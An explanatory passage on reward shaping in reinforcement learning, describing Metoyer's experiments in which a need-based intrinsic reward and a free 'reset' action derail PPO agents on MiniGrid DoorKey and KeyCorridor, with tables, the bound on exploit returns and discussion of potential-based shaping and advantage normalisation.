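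All these comparisons keep the cap, so they show the value of decay and filtering but not of the cap. A cap ensures that a wrong answer can't outrank a right one, but unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't preserve the ranking of models that are sometimes wrong. With the numbers used above, a model that gives familiar answers and is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of about 0.2 if its bonus is negligible. A model that gives surprising answers and is right only 55% of the time receives an average of 0.55 × 1.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.6.

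## Can a learner be misled when the best behaviour still solves the task?

An added reward can ruin training in two ways. It can give a useless behaviour a higher shaped return than solving the task, as happened with the noisy television in the eight-state corridor. It can also prevent the learner from ever finding how to solve the task, even when doing so is still the best policy under the shaped return.

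The theorems on shaping rule out only the first failure. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that they concern the end point of learning, not its speed. Wiewiora showed that a bad potential acts like a bad set of initial estimates. It can therefore slow learning by any amount and direct exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

A designer who knows one way to solve the task can usually tell the two failures apart by comparing that solution's shaped return with the trained agent's. In the corridor, watching television was worth about 5.7 per episode, more than a reward of 7 at the far end after discounting, so the bonus was at fault. If the agent instead earns less than the known solution, the learner has failed to maximise the reward it was trained on.

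### A reward for satisfied needs

Metoyer produced a failure of this second kind in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking something up sets the second to zero, and opening or closing a door sets the third to zero. The *drive* D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earns whatever reduction it achieves:

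Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.25. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, a step on which nothing happens gives a reward of about −0.019.

Metoyer trained PPO agents on the sum of this reward and the task reward, which is close to 1 for a quick solution. The tasks were DoorKey, the small MiniGrid map with the key and the locked door, and KeyCorridor, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

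MiniGrid gives the agent a seventh action, "done", which has no effect in either task. In some runs, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns the full 0.75. After that, the agent loses reward as its needs grow back, and each further use returns only what it has lost since the last one.

### Why no exploit can earn more than 0.75

Without discounting, the rewards form a telescoping sum, and only the first drive minus the last remains. The drive can't be negative, so the total is at most 0.75. With discounting, the total over T steps is

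D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the same limit holds whether the agent presses the reset button, picks up the key a hundred times or does both. An episode that doesn't solve the task earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75.

To find out whether solving the task earns more, Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of each task, searched for the shortest solution to each, and added up its rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. With needs growing by 1/160 per step, the shortest solution earned at least 1.42 on every DoorKey layout and at least 1.54 on every KeyCorridor layout. When the reset action was available, the best path Metoyer tried included one or two resets before the goal and earned at least 1.46. The best policy for any of these layouts therefore solves the task.

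The margin was smaller when the needs grew by 1/20 per step. In DoorKey, the shortest path then earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts, because the needs rose so much on the way. Dropping the key once and picking it up again raised the return to at least 0.97 on every layout. Metoyer calculated all these figures after the experiments, for an agent that can see the whole map.

### What the learners did

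Implementations of PPO usually rescale the advantages in each batch. Metoyer trained DoorKey agents with and without this normalisation, using 20 runs per setting, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
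| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents rewarded for satisfied needs solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. The reward for satisfied needs was thus very helpful when agents could not satisfy those needs directly, but worse than no added reward when they could.

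The agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73% to 92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Most of their episodes ran close to the limit of 640 steps. On the sampled layouts, they earned a discounted return of about 0.7, less than half that of the best solutions.

These agents failed to learn the task, rather than learning to press the button. Their choices remained almost random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the button on only 6% to 10% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among seven actions at random.

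Some agents without the reset action also failed. In the nine unsolved runs in the table's third row, the agent repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. This was a bad policy even under the shaped return, because the other two needs kept growing. When Metoyer replayed agents with the same behaviour from runs with a growth rate of 1/20, the best of 1,749 unsuccessful episodes had a discounted return of −0.54. The behaviour never developed with normalisation off, and in KeyCorridor it appeared early in training but later stopped.

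### A price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Typical episode length at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents succeeded in every run again, although they learned more slowly than agents without the action. The penalty didn't have to exceed the reward for pressing, since the first press still earned a net reward of 0.65. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy stopped pressing at a penalty of about 0.011.

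The penalty for pressing may have worked because it greatly reduced the return from aimless behaviour. An agent that acts at random presses on one step in seven. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, it loses about 1.4 in discounted return, roughly twice what it can earn from its needs. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses only 0.14.

### An untested explanation

Metoyer suggests that an almost random agent with the reset action already collects most of the 0.75, so it can learn little from the reward except when to press. The frequent small rewards for pressing then compete with the rare reward for reaching the goal.

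The reward formula suggests a further reason, which is that the reset action nearly removes the rewards for intermediate steps that had made the task learnable. The trained agents kept their average drive at around 0.03. If the three needs are equal, each is then about 0.1, so picking up the key earns 0.01 instead of 0.25.

This would explain the runs without normalisation, where agents failed in all 20 runs both with the task reward alone and with the added reward and the reset action. It doesn't explain the runs with normalisation, where the reset action made agents do worse than they did with the task reward alone. Metoyer's idea of competing rewards might explain that difference, but the experiments can't confirm it, because without normalisation both kinds of agent failed every time.

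The agents did not forget a skill they once had. They typically first reached the goal by chance, about 27,000 steps into a run of two million. In 77 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once but failed in the end, and only 7 of these runs showed even partial learning followed by a decline.

Metoyer had written down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Several of them concerned the mechanism:

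- Metoyer expected agents to keep pressing at a cost of 0.1 and to solve the task in about 3 of 20 runs. They solved it in all 20.
- A formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight of the reward was supposed to predict how often agents would pick up the key repeatedly. Lowering the discount factor should have nearly eliminated the habit, but it appeared in 7 of 10 runs, as before.
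- If the habit formed because agents had not yet found the goal, starting them near the goal should have reduced it to at most 4 of 20 runs. It appeared in 10, compared with 9 otherwise.
- Growing needs were supposed to hurry the agent along. Agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast.

The collapse is well established for these two tasks and this learner, since the differences are far too large to be chance, but the reasons for it are still a guess. All the runs used the same PPO settings, including a small entropy bonus, which matters because the failed agents acted almost at random.

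### How close this reward is to potential-based shaping

The agent observes its needs, so they can count as part of the state. With the potential Φ = −D, potential-based shaping would pay

Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁

and would set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Metoyer's reward lacks the factor γ and subtracts the actual drive on the last step. These two omissions produce the two subtracted terms in the formula for the total. With both corrections, every episode would earn exactly 0.75, whatever the agent did.

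Suppose the needs did not grow. An agent that pressed the reset button at once would earn 0.75 under either reward. An agent that never relieved a need would earn nothing under Metoyer's reward, but 0.75 under the potential-based one, mostly from rewards of 0.0075 per step. Metoyer's reward therefore favours relieving needs, and the theorems give no guarantee for it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards written by a language model, which also lack the discount correction. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which path is best.

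The experiments therefore don't contradict the theorems. The task reward was large enough to make solving the task the best policy, which Metoyer checked for each layout.

They also do not show that the corrected reward would have worked. The first press earns 0.75 in both versions, because the drive after it is zero. While the drive stays around 0.03, the two rewards differ by only about 0.0003 per step. An agent could plausibly fail in the same way with the corrected reward, but Metoyer did not test this.

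### A reward found by search

Metoyer had designed this reward by hand. Barto and colleagues had shown that searching many reward functions can find better ones, so an automated search might have avoided the failure. Metoyer (2026) tested this possibility in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using four needs: new views, pick-ups, drops, and changes to doors or boxes. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a growth rate, so the search had to choose twelve numbers. This time, Metoyer published the predictions before the search began.

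One search method focused on regions that had given good results, and another tried combinations at random. Each tested 120 rewards on DoorKey and on a task where the agent unlocks a door and picks up a box. Metoyer scored each run by its *learning-curve area*, the average success rate over all of training, and selected one reward from each method. The two selected rewards did about equally well on these tasks.

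Metoyer then tested both on a harder version of KeyCorridor that had played no part in the search.

| Added reward | Mean learning-curve area | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Count bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from the other search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

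The best searched reward clearly transferred to the new task, though it led to a full solution in only four runs. The hand-designed reward did better, but it had an advantage because in this task two of its three needs responded only to picking up keys and opening the locked door. Its third need gave a bonus for new views, as the searched rewards did.

When Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the best reward found by the search and a free reset action, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. In separate runs, agents with only the task reward had reached a mean area of 0.286. The agents with the reset action earned 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost the limit of 0.640 for this reward.

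Solving the task still earned a much higher return. An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal in 26 steps, the longest of the shortest paths in the earlier study, earns a discounted return of about 1.4. The search had selected a reward that gave bonuses for the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door change in each episode, which suited the training tasks well. One press meets all three conditions. The press action did not exist during the search, so the search did not penalise any candidate reward for being vulnerable to it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the tasks used to select rewards.

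### Where training departs from the theorems

Metoyer's agents saw only a seven-by-seven square of cells, while the calculated solutions used the whole map. This can't explain the collapse by itself, because the agents without the reset action had the same view. The best policy for an agent with this limited view probably still solves the task. Even after 200 steps of searching, reaching the goal would add about 0.1 to the 0.7 that the failed agents earned from their needs, bringing the total above 0.75.

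Potential-based bonuses cancel along every path if the designer calculates the potential from the true state, regardless of what the agent can see. But two places with different potentials may look identical to the agent, so it can receive different bonuses for what appears to be the same move. Bahrpeyma notes that if the potential depends on the agent's beliefs, the guarantee applies only to a problem whose state includes those beliefs.

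**Advantage normalisation.** The usual method subtracts the average advantage μ in a batch and divides by the standard deviation σ:

(A − μ) / σ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that normalising advantages changes the direction of the policy update, and that the averages are unreliable in small batches. Suppose one step in a batch of 512 has an advantage of 1 because the agent reached the goal, and all the other steps have an advantage of zero. Normalisation raises the 1 to about 23. If the other steps instead have advantages of plus or minus 0.1, the 1 rises only to about 9. Frequent small rewards can therefore weaken the effect of a rare large one, even if the small rewards cancel out on average.

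Designers still have a reason to keep normalisation on. When trained on the task reward alone, Metoyer's agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it.

PPO evaluates an action by the rewards over many later steps, and potential-based bonuses largely cancel over those steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives this as a reason for using an algorithm that learns from one step at a time instead. The cancellation may also partly explain why the displacement potential on *Mountain Car* was safe but unhelpful. But it is not always complete, since the potential based on the car's record did help PPO.

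Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their value estimates in a table. In a neural network, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so a misleading early bonus can affect states the agent has not visited. Some designers also compute the potential from the network's own value estimates, so the estimates and the reward depend on each other. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers have analysed this mutual dependence only for learners that use tables.

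Adding a constant to the potential can speed up learning, but it can also cause problems at the end of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to the reward for every ordinary step requires lowering the potential by 100 everywhere except at the end. The agent then receives an extra reward of 100 on the final step, whether it has reached the goal or fallen off a cliff. The discounted total of the added rewards is the same for every policy, but Müller and Kudenko warn that the agent may first concentrate on ending the episode by any means. If the designer raises the potential instead, the agent may learn to avoid every ending, including the goal.

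PPO discards its experience after each round of training, so replay did not affect Metoyer's results. Learners that reuse old steps can either recalculate a changing potential or store both potentials with each step. Storing them preserves the rewards the agent actually received, but the network then trains on rewards from many versions of the potential at once. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period and emptying the memory before changing it, which wastes experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options.
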